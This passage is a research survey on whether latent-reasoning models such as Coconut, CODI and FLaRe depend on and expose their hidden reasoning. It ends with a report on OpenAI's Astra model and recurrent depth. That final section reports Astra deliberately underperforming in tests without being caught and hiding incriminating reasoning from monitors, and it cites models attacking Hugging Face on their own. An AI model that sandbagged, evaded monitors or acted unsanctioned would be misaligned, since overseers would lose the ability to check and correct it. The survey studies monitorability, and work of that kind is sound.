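Changing the question shows that a vector tracks a calculation, but not that the model depends on the vector. Aswal and colleagues tested Coconut and CODI against control models, much as researchers compare a probe with one trained on random labels. Their most useful control has the same training stages as Coconut, but its latent steps are fixed tokens learned in training, so no vector feeds back from the top layer to the bottom. Another keeps the feedback but sometimes draws its training examples from the wrong stage.

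The first test was for signs of breadth-first search on ProsQA. As Coconut takes more latent steps, it puts more probability on the facts that lead to the right answer, and the probability becomes more concentrated. The model without feedback showed the same pattern, while the model with disrupted training stages showed the opposite, even though it had feedback. So the pattern seems to come from the order of training and not from the vectors the model feeds back.

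An arithmetic test measured how often a latent vector decodes to a correct intermediate result. The model without feedback did better than CODI on this test, although it solved only 26.4 per cent of the problems and CODI solved 41.8 per cent. Even a GPT-2 model trained to write its reasoning, with no latent training, showed some of the alternation between steps that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of a private scratchpad in CODI. In every model, the order of the latent steps matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps.

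They then removed the latent steps altogether:

| Model | ProsQA | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| No feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Disrupted stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's arithmetic score falls from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent without its latent steps, which shows that this network depends on them, but not that the task requires them. Coconut was not trained to answer arithmetic problems without latent steps, and a model can fail simply because its input has an unfamiliar form. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models with three modes were trained to do so. When their Coconut versions answered arithmetic problems at once, they scored within a percentage point of their latent-mode scores. One CODI version gained 5.9 points from its latent steps and the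 other lost 2.4.

The model in the last row of the table does better without its latent steps. Yet when Aswal and colleagues ran it on one arithmetic problem and copied in all the latent vectors from another, its output moved strongly towards the other problem's answer. The steps therefore influenced the answer when they were present, even though the model could also find it without them. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models can use their latent steps to varying degrees. On ProsQA, amplifying a few sensitive directions in Coconut's vectors could also change its answers, though some of these edits multiplied the directions by as much as 100, far outside the model's normal range.

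### Where the two papers disagree

Dilgren and Wiegreffe agree with Aswal and colleagues on most of the facts. Both groups find that latent steps are largely unnecessary on ProsQA but matter in arithmetic, where correct intermediate numbers often appear in the vectors. Both also say that finding a number there does not prove that the model uses it.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe think latent reasoning models probably solve the problems in the usual way, but in compressed form, and they call the models' processes largely interpretable. But Aswal and colleagues call latent steps hidden computation and warn of false interpretability, in which a vector appears to explain an answer that it did not produce.

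The control with solutions borrowed from other problems shows that the decoding method does not find just any numbers. The control without feedback shows that feedback is not what puts the numbers there. Both results are compatible with a model that calculates 30 and 40 on its way to 70. To settle whether the model does this, someone would have to replace the 30 in the second vector with 60, leave the question unchanged, and see whether the answer changes to 100.

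### States that disappear in longer chains

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, came closer to such a test by training a three-layer version of CODI on a simpler task. The model receives a list of numbers, starts with the first, and at each step multiplies its total by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

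For the numbers 7, 4 and 3, the intermediate state is 7 × 4 + 1 = 29. The answer is 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, which is 38 modulo 50.

With three numbers, the intermediate state could be decoded at all six latent steps, but copying vectors between runs changed the answer mainly at the start marker and the first two steps. For instance, copying those vectors from a run whose intermediate state was 30 should change the example's answer to 41. The state was just as easy to decode at later steps, but copying a single vector there had no effect. The last number in the list went directly to the answer without passing through the latent steps.

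In lists of four numbers, both intermediate states appeared. In longer lists, only the last one or two did, even with 32 numbers, where the teacher writes all 30 intermediate states. The others did not appear even when the student had up to 20 latent steps.

The model may not compute the missing states at all, because the task often makes them unnecessary. Multiplying by 25 modulo 50 gives 0 for every even number and 25 for every odd one, so the result preserves only whether the earlier state was even or odd. About 59 per cent of the possible inputs give the same result for at least some different states. A model can then get close to the right answer from the last few numbers and a rough summary of the rest, much as some transformers track permutations without computing every intermediate order.

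If the modulus is a prime such as 41, multiplying by any number from 1 to 40 can be undone, so every earlier input still affects the result. On long lists with prime moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate state became unreadable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a second task, where they could directly set how many steps merge states. Latent steps were therefore easiest to read on short problems and hardest to read on long ones without a shortcut, where a written record would be most useful.

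### What "faithful" can mean

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They studied models with up to 8 billion parameters and describe latent vectors as compressed, faithful encodings of reasoning steps. A linear map could turn latent vectors into close approximations of the hidden vectors a model produces when it writes out the same steps. Small edits to an early latent vector also changed up to 24 per cent of answers.

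But the edits were designed to make the correct answer more likely. They show that the vectors can influence the answer, as many vectors in a network can, but not that a vector means 30. The removal test suggests that most answers don't depend on the latent steps, since deleting all of them changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Replacing a problem's latent steps with those from another problem changed 2.5 per cent of answers, compared with 95 per cent for written reasoning. So the claim of faithfulness depends mainly on the resemblance between latent and written steps, and much less on evidence that the answer follows from the latent steps.

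### A latent model with its own decoder

If the output stage gives only fragments, a designer can train a better decoder along with the model. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, do this in a system called FLaRe. It works in three stages:

1. An encoder compresses a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder learns to write the solution back from them.
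2. A second model learns to produce such vectors from the question alone. It starts with random noise and refines all eight together over about 20 steps.
3. The same model reads the finished vectors and writes the answer. The decoder can translate them into text, but the answer does not need it.

To test whether answers depend on the latent reasoning, Ouali and colleagues changed one number in a question and inserted the latent reasoning from the changed version into the original. In Carmen's problem, they might take the vectors for 6 crosswords and insert them into the question about 3. The model would answer 100 if it relied on the inserted vectors and 70 if it relied on the question. They also checked how often they could read every intermediate result in the right order.

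| Method | Answer follows the inserted reasoning | All results readable in order |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | not tested |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.1% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| FLaRe | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| FLaRe after further training | 37.3% | 48.6% |

FLaRe did best among the latent methods, but all of them fell far short of written text. Some of the failures arose because the model had already reasoned badly about the changed question. When FLaRe could solve both versions of the question, its answer followed the inserted reasoning in 91 per cent of cases. Further training on its own correct solutions made the model more accurate but reduced this figure to 76 per cent, so a more accurate model can evidently depend less on the state that a reader sees.

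The comparison of readable results favours FLaRe, because the other methods had no trained decoder and the researchers looked only at the top token in each vector. FLaRe's decoder also has a problem long known from probes, because it can turn slightly faulty vectors into a well-formed solution. It has 3 billion parameters, three times as many as the main version of the model it explains. After further training, the decoded text reached the right answer on 62.6 per cent of problems, and the model itself on 59.1 per cent. So on at least 3.5 per cent of problems, a reader would have seen text that reached the right answer when the model had not.

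Increasing the number of vectors from 8 to 32 made them easier to decode. An early version of the decoder reproduced 99.4 per cent of written solutions exactly, up from 96.8 per cent. But the model's own accuracy fell from 47.1 to 25.4 per cent, because it had to generate every extra detail from the question.

| Test | Coconut and CODI | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Partly: the output stage often gives the right numbers, but rarely the operations | Fail: reading the vectors takes a trained decoder, though the system includes one |
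| Complete | Fail: the answer can also draw on the question directly | Fail, for the same reason |
| Used | Mixed: often unnecessary on logic tasks, more important in arithmetic | Partly: the answer usually follows the vectors when the model can solve both versions |
| Checkable | Fail: all the evidence comes from samples | Fail, for the same reason |

These models are all small. Most have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, and the largest has 8 billion. They also learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same decoding methods may not work on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

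### Looped transformers and the dispute over Astra

Coconut and CODI replace the written tokens, but a looped transformer keeps them and can do more reasoning between them. This design, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. The invented three-layer model could add only three numbers to a running total before it had to write something down. If it ran those layers twice, it could do six additions, enough to compute 4 + 7 + 5 + 9 + 6 without writing any intermediate totals.

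On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the report relied on an anonymous source familiar with Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

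Some researchers were alarmed by the report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if it was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July, investigators had few ways to work out what had happened apart from reading the models' chains of thought.

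Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Since GPT-4 could not do much in one step, Hashim takes this to suggest that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. This is the best argument for the less worrying interpretation, but it relies on a comparison with a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra's computation is than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced.

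Pachocki also wrote, in a post quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026), that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI's November study later gave one such reason, that better pretraining lets models do more without writing. Constantin points out that, before Astra, Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. A week after the first report, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still treated Astra's architecture as a rumour and questioned whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

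OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, confirms part of what the critics feared. It states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its reasoning text, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. The overview does not mention recurrent depth.

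| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | Press reports based on an anonymous source, which Pachocki did not deny |
| OpenAI limited its use to keep the reasoning readable | OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's safety overview |
| Recurrent depth made it harder to monitor | An inference by critics, which OpenAI has not confirmed |

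The experiments on Coconut and CODI cannot settle the last claim. Those models learned from written solutions, so researchers knew roughly which numbers to look for. The extra passes of a looped model need not correspond to any step a person would write. Researchers could test whether looping matters by training two models that differ only in whether they loop, then comparing how often monitors catch the same misbehaviour in each.
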